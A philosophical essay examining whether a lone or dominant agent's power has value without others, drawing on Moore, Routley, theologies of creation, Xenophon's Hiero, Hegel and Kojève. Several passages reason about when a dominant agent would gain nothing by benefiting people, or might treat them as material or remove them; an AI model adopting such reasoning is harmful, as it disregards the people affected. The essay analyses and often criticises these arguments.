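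In Chapter III of *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore said he thought it rational to aim at producing beauty even if no human being could ever see it. He asks us to imagine a world as beautiful as possible, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in perfect proportion, and then the ugliest world possible, a heap of filth. No human being has ever lived or could ever live in either world, so nobody will enjoy the first or be disgusted by the second. Moore still thought it better for the beautiful world to exist. He added that if we could do nothing better with our efforts, we would have a duty to make the world more beautiful.

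If Moore was right, a lone agent has a worthwhile use for its power that benefits nobody, not even itself. It could clean up the filth on a planet it would never visit.

Moore became less sure of this. In Chapter VI of the same book, he conceded that the value of unseen beauty is negligible compared with the value of being conscious of beauty. *The Last Man* (Lamb, 2018) traces his retreat. By 1912 Moore thought that nothing could be good in itself unless it contained some feeling and some other form of consciousness. In 1942 he wrote that no state of affairs can be good unless somebody is having an experience. It is also hard to be certain that we have left the observer out when we compare the two worlds, because we compare them by picturing them, and picturing a sunset is a lot like looking at one.

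The philosopher Richard Routley, later known as Richard Sylvan, invented another case in 1973, which Lamb quotes in full. The last man to survive the collapse of the world system kills every living thing he can, animal or plant, though "painlessly if you like". Routley was attacking a principle he thought was built into Western ethics, that people should be able to do as they wish provided they don't harm others and aren't likely to harm themselves irreparably. The last man seems to comply with this principle, at least if "others" means other people, but Routley says he acts wrongly.

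According to Lamb, the original example doesn't show that living things have value in themselves. But it does rule out explaining the wrong of killing them by their usefulness to people, because no people are left to use them, and the last living things might die only after the man does. Routley tentatively suggested that we could forbid actions that would harm others if they were there, but he found this "none too adequate".

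The last man isn't quite a lone agent, because animals have minds and could benefit from what he does. He could spend his remaining time feeding them. *The Modal Last Man* (Paraconsistent Mathematics, 2011) retells the story with a last person who cuts down all the trees for fun. If we leave out the animals, nobody else can gain or lose by what the person does.

Many of us still feel that it would be wrong for the last man to cut down the trees. This doesn't show that his power is worth anything, because leaving trees alone takes no power. Suppose instead that lightning starts a forest fire and he can put it out. If saving the forest is good, his power has a worthwhile use even though nobody benefits.

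People may feel less confident about the fire than about the cutting, which suggests that some of our disapproval is of the man himself. We would think badly of someone who spent his last days smashing empty bottles, even though nobody thinks they are important to preserve. Lightning has no character to disapprove of, so if we still want the man to put out the fire, we probably do care about the forest.

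### Whether one valuer is enough

Paraconsistent Mathematics reports, from a talk by Lamb, that Routley answered his own puzzle by saying that a thing can have value even if no actual sentient being values it. Moore came to think that value requires at least one mind having an experience. Sidgwick thought that beauty and knowledge have value only if they contribute to someone's happiness or perfection. They disagree about whether a world without minds can have value, but none of these views requires a world to contain more than one mind to have value.

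Sidgwick's view therefore offers the dependence claim less help than it first appears to. His complaint about Moore's beautiful world would be that nobody is there to enjoy it. If we put a lone agent in that world and let it admire the sunsets, the complaint no longer applies. The agent's own happiness is happiness, and a utilitarian has no reason to ignore it because it belongs to the only person there. (Sidgwick wrote of human existence, but he also noted that most utilitarians count the pleasures of animals.)

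In Chapter VI, Moore imagined a single person who spends eternity contemplating beautiful scenery and enjoying the company of admirable people, none of which is real. He judged that a universe containing only this person would be greatly inferior to one in which the scenery and the people existed. It would lack whatever good there is in their existence, and it would also be worse simply because the person's beliefs would be false.

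A lone agent's life can be greatly inferior to a life with others and still have value. Moore thought the most valuable things we know of are the pleasures of human intercourse and the enjoyment of beautiful objects. Missing the pleasures of real human intercourse is a serious loss, but a lone agent can still enjoy beautiful objects, and Moore held that appreciating them is a great good even when they are illusory.

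A lone poet without critics is more likely to be mistaken in thinking his poems superb, and it is harder for him to know how good they are, but they could still be good. Someone might object that a single valuer is a poor judge, and that perhaps a poem can't be good if its author is the only person who will ever like it. But a mathematical proof is valid or invalid whether or not anyone checks it. And if good poems are those that competent readers would admire, the poet's might qualify even though there are no readers.

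### Separating loneliness from worthlessness

Moore tested whether a thing is good in itself by imagining a universe that contained nothing else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) calls this test the method of isolation.

Cases about a lone agent test whether power and intelligence have value in isolation. Even if the cases showed that they don't, other people might be only a condition of their value, as an orchestra is for conducting, and not the ones who benefit.

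A more obvious problem with these thought experiments is that being alone makes people unhappy. When Cicero asks who could endure perfect solitude, readers imagine how dreadful they would feel. They may then mistake the solitary person's loneliness for evidence that everything he has is worthless.

Aristotle says that his judgement depends on human nature. Adult tigers live mostly alone, and a tiger that could reason about the question might find it obvious that no one would choose the whole world on condition of sharing it. Humans aren't mistaken to react as they do, since loneliness is bad for them, and a human ruler should take that into account before driving everyone away. But we can infer little from their reaction about an agent that doesn't get lonely.

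Moore's person with the imaginary friends helps here because he is alone but not lonely. Suppose he spends his days nursing sick friends who don't exist. He is kind and skilful, and he enjoys the work, but it does nobody any good. If we feel that his nursing is wasted, we can't be reacting to loneliness. Suppose he also spends his evenings on geometry. Since his theorems are true even though his friends are imaginary, it is much harder to say that the evenings are wasted too.

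We can also alter Archytas's story about the traveller so that he loses his beneficiaries, his witnesses and his company one at a time.

Suppose instead that he has company but no one to benefit. He visits the heavens with a party of astronomers who see everything he sees. They admire his eye for detail and are pleasant to talk to, but they would be just as well off if he had stayed at home. He might feel a little useless, but he would probably enjoy the trip. If a dominant agent wanted only such company from others, it could be content with companions whose lives it did nothing to improve.

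Suppose the traveller loses only his witnesses. He comes home and lives among friends, but nobody ever finds out where he has been. He publishes star charts anonymously, and they save sailors from shipwreck. He has lost the pleasure of telling the story, which was what Archytas cared about, but the sailors' safe return is worth far more than that pleasure.

Suppose he loses only his company. He can never come back, but his charts reach the sailors with his name on them, and through a telescope he can see the statue they have put up in his honour. He may be lonely and wretched up there, but his knowledge still has value because it is saving lives.

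Finally, we can suppose that there are no other people, and that the traveller is a creature who has never been lonely and never will be. His charts are now useless, because there are no sailors. He still understands the order of the heavens and enjoys looking at it, and the story gives us no reason to call that worthless. But we should be cautious about this version too, because it is the closest to a mind that has always been alone, and none of us has any idea what it would be like to be one.

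## Why a perfect God would create anything

Theologians have argued for centuries about a supreme agent that has no one else to benefit. The God of classical theology depends on nothing outside himself and has unlimited power and knowledge. *Review of William Rowe, Can God Be Free?* describes him as "perfectly blissful, lacking in nothing needed or desired". Without the world he made, he would be alone. The arguments about him concern what such an agent would have reason to do, so we can follow them and find mistakes in them without believing in him.

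The difficulty takes the form of a dilemma. If creating the world brought God some gain, he lacked something beforehand, so he wasn't perfect. If it brought him no gain, it is hard to see why he did it. (Many theologians place God outside time, so "beforehand" is a loose way of speaking. They can ask the same question by comparing a reality that contains only God with one that also contains a world.)

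The dilemma would be easy to escape if others already existed, because God could act for their benefit without needing anything. A woman who has just eaten may cook for a hungry neighbour, and this doesn't show that she is still hungry herself. But until God creates someone, there is no one else to benefit.

### Reasons that God could ignore

According to Mawson's *Why might God create?* (2022), Baruch Spinoza thought that God could have no reason to create anything other than himself, and partly for that reason identified God with the universe. Gottfried Leibniz thought that everything must have a sufficient reason, and so God had to create the best of all possible worlds. This seems to imply that God had to create this world exactly as it is, although Leibniz tried to avoid saying so.

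Traditional theists reject both conclusions. They hold that God created the world freely and would have been no less perfect if he had remained alone. Mawson tries to show that they can believe this and still hold that God had a reason to create.

Mawson borrows a distinction from the philosopher Mark Murphy. You can't set aside a requiring reason without being irrational, unless you have other requiring reasons at least as strong. If you have promised to meet one friend and another has a minor accident in front of you, you could reasonably stay to help or go on to keep your promise, but you couldn't reasonably leave the injured friend just because you felt like a walk. A justifying reason makes an act reasonable, but you can ignore the reason without being irrational. Mawson's favourite colour is navy blue, which gives him a reason to put on a navy tie, but he isn't irrational if he picks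 another on a whim.

Mawson thinks God probably had only justifying reasons, both for creating and for not creating. If God stayed alone, everything in reality would be perfect. If he created people, reality would contain new kinds of value, because people can be brave, sacrifice themselves and struggle against temptation, and God can't. Mawson is inclined to think that neither reality is better than the other.

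Even if staying alone were better, Mawson thinks that God could still reasonably create. On his view, requiring reasons come from the good or harm that an act does to someone, and God would harm nobody by giving up the purity of being alone. Nor would he let anyone down by creating nothing. Mawson compares him to someone who inherits an empty dog kennels and may either breed puppies there or leave it closed. (Whether merely possible people could give God a reason to create them is a separate dispute.)

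This is a good answer to the dilemma, because God can value variety without lacking anything. But a wish for variety isn't a wish to benefit anyone. Bravery requires danger, so a God who wanted only variety would have some reason to make a frightening world. Mawson rules out the worst of these worlds with a separate principle, the love constraint, which says that God must do the best for any morally significant creatures he makes, if there is a best for them. So God's love protects the creatures, but his reason for creating them could have been something else.

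### Edwards on power that does nothing

Jonathan Edwards came closer to the dependence claim by arguing from the premise that abilities are valuable only through their uses. His dissertation on why God made the world begins with attributes that are abilities to produce certain effects. Power is the ability to produce great effects, and wisdom is the ability to arrange things well. Edwards argues that if God had made no world, his power would have been "dormant and useless as to any effect", and he would have had nothing to arrange wisely and nobody to treat justly. God would have known he had these attributes even without creating a world.

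Edwards next argues that an ability gets its value from what it is an ability to do, so a sufficiency for some work is "no further valuable, than the work itself is valuable". The ability to whistle, for example, can't be worth more than whistling. Since God values his own power and wisdom, and always judges correctly, they must be valuable, and so must what they enable him to do. Edwards concludes that God wanted to exercise them as an end in itself.

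Edwards argues that because God's power is excellent, it must have a worthwhile use. The dependence claim uses the same principle in the opposite direction, concluding that a lone agent's power is worthless because it has no worthwhile use.

The principle doesn't require anyone to do the work. The power to make a splendid world could be excellent in a God who never made one, just as a fire extinguisher can be excellent even if nobody ever needs it. Edwards says only that such power would have been useless "as to any effect", not that it would have been worthless.

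It also doesn't follow that God has a reason to create an occasion for using his abilities, any more than the doctor with the unused cure has a reason to spread the disease. Edwards noticed this himself earlier in the dissertation, where he describes a man who starts a family because he loves company. Once the man has a family, he values peace and justice in it for their own sake, but he didn't start it to settle its quarrels justly. Edwards says God's love of justice likewise explains why he treats his creatures justly, but doesn't have to explain why he made them.

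If so, Edwards has to show that God's power and wisdom differ from his justice in this respect. Perhaps they do, since a composer may write a symphony because she loves composing, without first seeing a need for one. But she can do that without an audience, and God can exercise power and wisdom by making galaxies with nobody in them.

Edwards needs further steps to explain why God would make other minds. He first treats other people as witnesses. He thinks it is good for them to know God's perfections, which would otherwise remain hidden, and good for those who know these perfections to love them. He treats other people as beneficiaries only in the last step, where he thinks it is good for God's own knowledge, holiness and happiness to flow out to them, like water from a fountain.

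Creatures can also give God occasions to use attributes that do the creatures no good. The theologian R. T. Mullins points out that Edwards counted wrath among God's essential attributes and thought that God could exercise it only on creatures who deserved it. Edwards also says that God aims to satisfy justice by damning sinners eternally. On this view, the damned let God exercise his attributes just as the saints do.

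### Whether Edwards's God needs the world

Edwards also insisted that God is infinitely happy by himself and can't receive anything from his creatures. He expected the objection that a God who creates for a purpose must be trying to get something he doesn't have. He replied that God takes real pleasure in his creatures' happiness but doesn't get that pleasure from them, just as the sun gets nothing from a jewel that shines in its light. He added that a fountain's overflowing doesn't mean it is short of water.

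He also argued that everyone who thinks God had a purpose faces the same objection. Someone who says God created people purely for their own sake still has to admit that God wanted them to be happy and is pleased when they are. That is a fair reply to his rivals, but it doesn't explain how a being who already has everything could want anything.

The picture of the fountain may not be enough of an explanation, because Edwards also says God would be less happy if anything could prevent him from exercising his goodness and other perfections. He adds that God regards the spreading of his glory as part of his own completeness, "as though he were not in his most glorious state without it". It seems, then, that God would have lacked something if there had been no world.

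Edwards answers that nothing can prevent God from creating. He also says that the world has always been equally present to God's mind, so creating it didn't make him happier. This means that God has never lacked the enjoyment of his creatures, but it doesn't show that he would have been just as happy without that enjoyment.

Edwards's God seems to be independent in the sense that no creature can withhold anything from him, but whether there are creatures still makes a difference to him. A man who gets hungry but owns an orchard that can never fail is independent in the same sense. He depends on nobody for his food and has never missed a meal, but apples still matter to him. Mullins also concludes that on Edwards's view God had to create a universe, which traditional theists deny.

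Edwards considered the objections that a God who creates for his own glory is selfish and that his creatures owe him no thanks. He replied that when God seeks his own glory he also seeks his creatures' good, and vice versa, because their happiness consists in knowing, loving and rejoicing in him. Edwards compared the two aims to lines that look separate at first but meet at the same centre.

This step explains how God's concern for himself benefits his creatures, at least those he saves. It works only if rejoicing in God really is best for them. If a human king said that his subjects' happiness consisted in admiring him, and that demanding their admiration was therefore generous, most of us would want to know whether his subjects agreed.

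### Goodness that spreads itself

Edwards's fountain illustrates an older principle, which theologians associate with Dionysius, that goodness by its nature spreads itself. A teacher who shares none of her knowledge may be learned, but it would be odd to call her a good teacher. If God is perfect goodness, the principle suggests that he would share that goodness even if he gained nothing by it.

The philosopher Norman Kretzmann thought that the principle leads to a conclusion theologians don't want. As Rapaglia explains in *Must God create a world?* (2015), Kretzmann argues that if God is goodness itself, and spreading is essential to goodness, then God creates because of his nature and not by free choice.

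Rapaglia defends the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas, who accepted the principle but held that God created freely. Rapaglia argues that Kretzmann misunderstands what kind of cause goodness is. Kretzmann treats it as an efficient cause, which produces an effect by acting, as a fire heats a room. For Aquinas, goodness is primarily a final cause, an end that agents act for. People can climb a mountain for the view, for example, without the view pushing them up the slope.

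God's end is his own goodness, which he already has. He necessarily wills that goodness but needs nothing else to have it, so he can create or not. In *Must God Create?*, Menssen and Sullivan (1995) also conclude that arguments from the idea that goodness naturally spreads itself fail to show that God must create, and they reject the arguments derived from Leibniz too.

This answer protects God's freedom, but it makes his reason for creating harder to find. Mullins argues that God wills his own goodness whether or not he makes a universe, so his willing it can't by itself explain why he made one. Aquinas's defenders can say that God made the world as an expression of his goodness, but they would still need to explain what made the expression worth having.

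Rapaglia adds that, in Christian teaching, goodness already spreads as fully as possible within the Trinity, the three divine persons who are one God. If so, God doesn't need a world to satisfy the principle. But Rapaglia thereby concedes that perfect goodness needs someone to share with, and relies on revelation for the claim that God already has someone. The argument therefore doesn't help us work out what a solitary agent would do.

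Boethius listed five things in which people look for happiness: pleasure, riches, power, dignity and fame. Aquinas says God's happiness includes the best version of each. God's power is infinite might, his dignity is his rule over all beings, and his fame is the admiration of every mind that knows him. Without a world, God would have nobody to rule, and the only mind that knew him would be his own. But Aquinas thinks perfect happiness consists in an act of understanding, and God can understand himself perfectly without creating anything.

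### Whether a perfect being needs company

Richard of St Victor, a twelfth-century theologian, thought a perfect being could not be happy alone. In *De Trinitate* (*On the Trinity*), he argues that charity, the highest kind of love, has to be love for someone else. *Richard of St. Victor's Condilectus* (Ngien, 2003) summarises his view as "Where there is only one person, there is no love."

Joseph sets out Richard's argument from happiness in *Richard of St. Victor's De Trinitate, Ch.17*. If there were only one divine person, he would neither give supreme love to anyone nor receive it, and would therefore lack the pleasure of mutual love. Nothing is better than that pleasure, so he would not be supremely happy. But a divine person is perfect, and so must be supremely happy. Therefore, if there is one divine person, there are at least two.

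Richard then argues for a third divine person, because two people who love each other perfectly will want someone else to share in that love. According to *Richard of St. Victor's Argument from Love and Contemporary Analytic Theology* (Bray, 2022), Richard stops at three because there are only three ways for a divine person to love. One person gives love without first receiving it, one returns love and also gives it, and one only returns it. A fourth would have to love in the same way as one of these, and so would be the same person.

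The obvious objection is that the argument assumes its conclusion. Someone who thinks a solitary God could be perfectly happy will deny that perfect happiness includes the pleasure of being loved by someone else. Seneca's Jupiter, for example, is absorbed in his own thoughts while there is no world, and apparently doesn't miss being loved.

The philosopher Dale Tuggy, whom Bray quotes, describes a God who creates nothing and loves only himself. Because this God knows everything, he can imagine perfectly what loving someone else would be like. Tuggy calls him "perfect, yet perfectly alone", and can find no contradiction in the description. He suggests that a being can be perfectly loving if it is disposed to love others, even if no others exist. On this view, a loving disposition, like a fire extinguisher, can be as good as possible without being used.

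Bray replies that it is better to love than merely to be disposed to love, and that loving others as well as oneself brings more joy than loving oneself alone. Both claims are plausible, at least about us. But to reach Richard's conclusion, we also have to assume that a perfect being must have as much joy as possible. In the comments on Joseph's post, one reader doubts that joy has a maximum. If it is always possible to be happier, then the fact that a solitary God could have had more joy doesn't by itself make him imperfect. Aquinas thought that we can discover the Trinity only through faith, and *Perfection and the Necessity of the Trinity in Aquinas* (2019) describes the arguments for it as probable ones that theologians can offer once they have accepted it.

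Even if Richard is right, a God who wanted perfect love could not get it by making human beings. *Love for a Third* (Theopolis Institute, 2014) explains that Richard thinks perfect charity requires the beloved to be the lover's equal, and human beings are not God's equals. If God already has two equals who love him perfectly, he has even less need of us.

Applied to a dominant agent, Richard's argument would favour making a rival or a copy of itself over looking after its inferiors. The theologian Keith Ward, whom Bray also discusses, objects that love between perfect beings would be nearly empty, because real love involves learning, sacrifice and putting up with each other's faults. If Ward is right, inferiors might be better company than Richard thought, but only for an agent that could learn from them and be hurt by them. Bray answers that we would rather have a lover who knew us completely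 and would never reject us. But our wanting such love from a supreme agent doesn't show what it would want from us.

### A God whom nothing can move

Mullins argues that, on one influential conception, God has no reason to create anything. The classical theists he has in mind believe that God is outside time, unchangeable and without parts. They also believe that he is impassible, which means that he can't suffer and that nothing outside himself can influence him. On their view, his happiness comes entirely from himself.

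Mullins adds that a perfectly rational God always acts for a reason, and then asks what reason he could have had for creating the universe. It can't be the value of the universe or the happiness of the creatures, because either would be something outside God that influenced his choice. If God created in order to exercise his power, he had a desire that only creating could satisfy, but classical theists say that he has no unfulfilled desires. He can't have wanted more glory either, since he already has all of it. Mullins concludes that we can't consistently hold that God is impassible, perfectly rational, and the creator of the universe.

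Mawson would resist the assumption about rationality, because he thinks God may act on a whim without being irrational. A classical theist might instead ask why considering a universe's value should count as being influenced from outside, since a universe that doesn't exist can't act on anyone and the thought of it is God's own. But Mullins cites theologians who can't give this reply, because they say God wills creatures only for his own sake, not for any good in the creatures themselves.

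Mullins's argument is therefore strongest against a God who can't respond to the good of others. Power and happiness don't by themselves make an agent unable to do this. A happy person can notice that a child is cold and still have a reason to fetch a blanket. If nothing about the child could move her, she would be in the position Mullins describes, and making her less happy wouldn't change that.

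### Whether creating makes things worse

Everitt (2006), in *The Argument from Imperfection*, goes further and argues that a perfect God would have had a reason not to create. If only God existed, everything would be perfect. Creation adds things that are ignorant, weak or unkind, and even the best of them might not have existed, which Everitt counts as an imperfection because God exists necessarily. Creating anything would therefore make reality worse, which a perfect God would never do. But things that might not have existed do exist, and God would have had to create them, so Everitt concludes that there is no such God.

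Everitt's best reply is to the claim that creation adds new goods such as courage and compassion. He points out that these are good only because something else is bad. People in pain are better off with compassionate friends than without them, but nobody should cause pain in order to produce compassion. This is also a good reply to the idea that an agent's unused virtues give it a reason to create people who need them.

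Everitt rejects the suggestion that God created people out of generosity, asking "For to whom is the generosity initially shown?" Once people exist, God can be generous to them by giving them decent lives. But Everitt thinks creating them can't itself be a favour, because there is nobody yet to receive it.

The weak point in Everitt's argument is the move from "imperfect" to "worse". Suppose the world's only poem is perfect. If someone writes another that is merely good, the average quality of poetry goes down, but it would be strange to say that things have got worse. He answers that if God together with the world were better than God alone, God would not be unsurpassable. But a pianist can be the best in the world even if she sounds better with an orchestra, because the orchestra isn't a better pianist than she is.

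Others have replied that God's value is infinite, so adding a finite world leaves the total unchanged. Everitt objects that a horrific world would also leave the total unchanged, so God would have no reason to prefer a wonderful world to a terrible one. Mawson raises a similar doubt by imagining an angel who has always enjoyed the sight of God, and then the same angel enjoying it twice as intensely. Both worlds contain infinite bliss, but the second is clearly better.

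Everitt's argument is about whether to create imperfect things. It would be much more alarming if a dominant agent applied it to people who already exist, because if imperfect people make reality worse, getting rid of them would seem to make it better. Mawson offers an answer to this. He thinks God is free to ignore the reason purity gives him to remain alone, but that harm to existing people gives an agent a requiring reason, which it can't ignore for the sake of purity.

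### A finite agent in God's place

A finite dominant agent can have needs, so it doesn't face the original dilemma. A king may keep farmers because he needs food, for example. But the more power he has, the less he needs from others, and the closer he comes to the position of God, for whom theologians struggled to find a motive to create. If he keeps the farmers only for their grain, they should worry once he has a machine that can make food without them.

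A dominant agent also exists in a world that already has other people in it. Those people could receive its generosity, which answers Everitt's question about who would. Edwards's story about the family also fits this case better than it fits God before creation, since someone who never wanted a family can still care about being fair to the one he has. But the man Edwards describes loves justice, and a dominant agent may not love justice.

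In theology, God's goodness fills this gap. Mawson's love constraint, Edwards's love of justice and the principle that goodness spreads itself all rely on it. If we keep the power but remove the goodness, Edwards's argument supports only the claim that a great power should produce great effects. A king could do that by building an enormous pyramid, even if the builders were miserable.

Edwards's defence of God against the charge of selfishness doesn't apply to a dominant agent either. He imagines a perfectly wise and impartial judge who decides how much regard each being deserves, according to its greatness and goodness together. God gets supreme regard because all creatures together are like dust on the scales beside him. But Edwards says that no created individual is great enough to outweigh all the rest, so a finite agent that put itself before everyone else would be selfish by his standard.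 Even immense power might not make an agent an exception, because Edwards says that the regard should be "compounded" of greatness and goodness. In the language of ratios, "compounded" means multiplied, so if we take the word literally, an agent with immense power and no goodness would deserve no regard.

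## What tyrants and masters gain from the people they rule

Unlike God before creation, a human ruler already has other people around him. Xenophon's *Hiero* is an imaginary dialogue about what such a ruler gets from them. The poet Simonides asks Hiero, the tyrant of Syracuse, how a tyrant's life compares with a private citizen's. To Simonides' surprise, Hiero answers that a tyrant has fewer pleasures and more pains, largely because his subjects fear him.

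### Praise from frightened people

In Xenophon's *Hiero*, Simonides points out that everyone praises a tyrant and nobody insults him to his face. Hiero replies that he gets no pleasure from people's silence when he knows they are thinking ill of him, or from their praise when he suspects flattery. He later says the same about honours, because people stand up for him and make way for him in the street only because they have to. Of such services he says "they are not honours" (E. C. Marchant's translation). He adds that people give presents even to men they hate, especially when they are most afraid of them.

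Affection is a bigger problem for Hiero. He loves a young man called Dailochus and wants only what Dailochus gives willingly. An ordinary lover knows that nobody forced a kindness, so he can take it as a sign of affection, but Hiero can't, because frightened people imitate affection as well as they can. He adds that the people who plot against tyrants are most often the ones who claim to love them most.

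When people fear a ruler, their praise is poor evidence of what they think. Some of the praise the tyrant Hiero hears may well be sincere, but he can't tell which. If he could read minds, he could enjoy the sincere praise and ignore the rest, even though his subjects would be just as afraid.

Hiero also gets rid of the people whose good opinion would mean most to him. He says that tyrants can recognise merit as well as anyone, but they fear the brave because they might fight for freedom, the wise because they might plot, and the just because the public might prefer them as rulers. Once he has killed them, he has to rely on the unjust, the self-indulgent and the servile.

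Simonides asks why, if tyranny is so miserable, no tyrant has ever given it up. Hiero answers that he can't, because he could never repay everyone he has robbed, serve all the prison terms he has imposed, or give a life for each person he has killed.

### What Simonides's advice assumes

Simonides says that Hiero can rule and still be loved. He should hand out prizes himself and leave punishments to others, as the Athenian official in charge of a choral competition awards the prizes while other people drill the singers. The prizes should go to good soldiers, farmers and merchants, and to anyone who finds the city a new source of revenue. His mercenaries should protect all the citizens as well as him. He should spend money on walls, temples and harbours rather than on his palace. He should compete with the rulers of other cities to make his own the most prosperous, rather than race chariots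 against private citizens, who will envy him if he wins and laugh at him if he loses. Simonides promises that if Hiero does all this, his subjects will adore him and protect him of their own accord.

Simonides does show how a ruler's need for others gives him a reason to benefit them, which step 4 of the four-step argument was supposed to show. But his reasoning depends on facts about Hiero, who wants to be loved, as Simonides remarks before giving the advice, fears being murdered, and is always short of money to pay his guards. A tyrant who didn't care about love might still follow the advice to be safer and richer. A dominant agent that nobody could threaten, that had everything it needed and that didn't want love would gain nothing by following it.

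Even a tyrant who wants love may not need to do much good to get it. Simonides argues that people are more pleased by a greeting or a gift from a ruler than by the same from a private citizen, and that half the gift would be enough. He says this to encourage Hiero, but it also means that Hiero could win plenty of gratitude with small favours. Similarly, if he leaves punishments to others, his reputation will improve even if the punishments are no milder.

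Simonides tells Hiero to keep his mercenaries even after he has won his subjects' affection, because some people become more unruly the better you treat them. With armed men still around, Hiero might keep wondering whether people mean what they say. Simonides also doesn't ask how free people are under a kind master who could stop being kind. He speaks last, so we never find out whether Hiero takes the advice or whether it works.

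The dialogue is weak evidence about real tyrants. It is set in about 474 BC, more than forty years before Xenophon was born. According to *Xenophon the Literary Critic* (2017), Xenophon deliberately borrowed from the conventions of victory odes, poems honouring winners at the games that often comment on praise and slander. Hiero also has a motive to exaggerate his misery. He says that tyrants fear wise men, so he might want to discourage his wise visitor from coveting his position. At most, the dialogue describes a kind of ruler who could exist, and we would need other evidence to know how many real rulers were like him.

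### Hegel's master and servant

Hiero complains that he can't trust the praise he hears. The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel described a master who would be dissatisfied even with praise he could trust. In *The Phenomenology of Mind* (1807), Hegel starts by claiming that a self-conscious being fully exists as one only when another self-conscious being acknowledges it. He then tells a story about two such beings meeting.

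Each is certain of himself but not of the other, whom he sees as just another living object. Each wants to prove that he is independent and not tied to staying alive. He can prove it only by risking his life, so they fight, each trying to kill the other.

If one of them dies, the survivor has shown that he was willing to risk his life, but nobody is left to acknowledge it. Killing the other person therefore defeats the purpose of the fight.

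The fight can also end when one of them gives in because he finds that he cares too much about living. He becomes the servant, and the winner becomes the master. (Hegel's word for the servant is often translated as "slave", but Siep (2014), in *Hegel on the Master-Slave Relation*, notes that he is not necessarily a slave, though he has no rights and no contract with his master.) The servant now works to prepare things, and the master only has to enjoy them.

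The master also has someone who acknowledges him, but Hegel calls this recognition "one-sided and unequal". In full recognition, each would regard the other as he regards himself. The master wanted an independent person to confirm his own independence, but by winning he made the only person who could do so dependent on him. He doesn't recognise that person as an equal, so the acknowledgement can't give him the confirmation he fought for.

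The servant does better in the long run than the master, whose satisfaction disappears as soon as he has consumed what the servant made. The servant has feared for his life, and the fear has shaken his attachment to everything he took for granted. His work then teaches him to hold back his desires and shape things that last. When he looks at what he has made, he sees that he has a mind of his own.

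The master's problem differs from Hiero's. If Hiero overheard two slaves agreeing that he is a great ruler, he should be delighted. They wouldn't know he was listening, so they would have no reason to flatter him, and he would finally have praise he could trust. Hegel's master would still be dissatisfied if he overheard the same praise, because he doesn't think slaves are the kind of people whose recognition counts.

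But a dependent person can be an excellent judge. Wealthy Romans owned educated Greek slaves, and a slave who taught the children might have been the best judge of poetry in the house. If his owner wrote poems and could get an honest opinion from him, that opinion would be valuable. The slave couldn't give his owner the recognition of an independent equal, but most people don't write poems to get that kind of recognition.

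If Hegel is right that self-consciousness requires acknowledgement, a lone agent isn't fully self-conscious, which is a worse problem than having useless power. This is hard to believe of a castaway, who presumably still knows who he is after twenty years alone. Hegel could reply that the castaway grew up among people who acknowledged him. We have no example of a mind that has always been alone, so we can't easily test the claim. Even if it is true, it implies only that an agent needs acknowledgement from someone independent, whose life could go badly in every other way.

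The story also may not be about real masters. Siep reports that recent scholars have argued that the chapter isn't about social practices or historical events, and that for some of them the master and servant only illustrate relations between logical categories. If they are right, we can learn almost nothing from it about slave owners. Even if the chapter is about real masters, it only describes what happens to a master who wants recognition from an equal. We would have to look at actual masters to find out whether they wanted it.

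### Kojève and Strauss on what rulers want

Alexandre Kojève, a philosopher who taught a famous seminar on Hegel in Paris in the 1930s, thought the story of the master and servant was about history. Arthur (1983) calls this reading quasi-Marxist and says it puts the story at the centre of Hegel's book.

Kojève (1969), in *An Introduction to the Reading of Hegel*, holds that a desire for other people's desire makes us human. I want you to value me and to adopt my view of my own worth, not just to have the things you value. He thinks people show their humanity by risking their lives to be valued in this way.

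The master has risked his life for recognition but has received it only from a slave, whom he uses as a thing. Patrick Riley's *Introduction to the Reading of Alexandre Kojève* quotes Kojève as calling mastery "tragic" and "an existential impasse". The master enjoys not working but isn't satisfied. He seems to have no way out, because if he frees the slave to make the slave's respect count, he is no longer the slave's master.

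A master might try to change what his slave believes. In Kojève's view of history, as First Things' *Masters and Slaves* describes it, masters who have defeated their slaves outwardly try to dominate them inwardly too, by getting them to agree that the masters rule by right. A ruler who wants sincere admirers may therefore have a reason to control schools and rewrite the history books. If he succeeded, his subjects might be worse off than subjects who hated him and knew why.

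The political philosopher Leo Strauss published *On Tyranny*, a study of the *Hiero*, in 1948. Kojève replied in an essay, *Tyranny and Wisdom*, arguing that Hiero was describing the master's predicament. A ruler who wants recognition needs people who can give it freely, and the more of them the better, so he has a reason to free slaves, emancipate women and educate everyone. Kojève thought this would eventually lead to a single state in which everyone recognised everyone else as an equal.

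This is a much better argument for step 4 than most, because education and freedom usually do benefit people. But it would give a dominant agent a reason to free people only if the agent wanted recognition, and Kojève himself allowed that rulers can have another motive. He thought people sometimes work purely for the joy of carrying out a project, as when a child alone on a beach makes sand pies that nobody will see, or a painter covers the cliffs of a desert island with pictures though he knows he will never leave. A ruler with this motive would need his subjects only as material for his project.

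Strauss denied that a desire for recognition explains human life. He thought that political men want love from people in general, whatever those people are like. This fits Hiero, who seems to care more about affection than about honour. It also makes the servant's regard more valuable than Hegel thought, because a master who wants everyone to love him wants love from his inferiors too. Strauss thought that philosophers mainly want the truth, and can be satisfied with their progress toward it without other people's admiration to confirm it. If so, intelligent people don't need an audience, and powerful people need one only if they want to be loved.

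Strauss and Kojève argued from old texts and general views about human nature, which cannot show how many rulers want recognition, love or something else.

### Masters who are satisfied

Hegel's master can get recognition only from his servant, because there are only two people in the story. Real masters usually know other masters. Hiero says that being richer than private citizens pleases a tyrant no more than beating amateurs pleases an athlete, but that it hurts him to have less than other rulers, whom he regards as his true rivals. A slave owner could likewise get all the recognition he wanted from other slave owners. He would still need his slaves for their work, and perhaps so that he could own more of them than the other owners did.

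A dominant agent has no equals, so it can't escape the impasse in this way. But it may not need them, because esteem from inferiors can be worth something. A concert pianist usually enjoys the applause even if nobody in the hall can play. A grandmother is delighted when a two-year-old runs to the door to meet her, and she doesn't mind that he is too young to judge her character. Kojève seems to treat recognition as worthless unless it comes from an equal, which is too strict.

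If a dominant agent enjoyed the affection of weaker beings, this would give those beings some protection, but not necessarily much. People like affectionate dogs, which is one reason they look after them. It is also a reason to breed dogs that can't help being affectionate.

Many masters may not want esteem from anyone. Hegel's master enjoys what his servant produces, so mastery can satisfy someone who fought for material goods, though not someone who fought for recognition. Hiero's subjects are no use to him as admirers, but they still pay for his army. Other rulers may want only obedience, or may like frightening people.

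### Needing people without benefiting them

The dependence claim is true of a tyrant's power over others, which can't exist without them. But he may need them as subjects, witnesses or victims, none of whom has to benefit from his rule.

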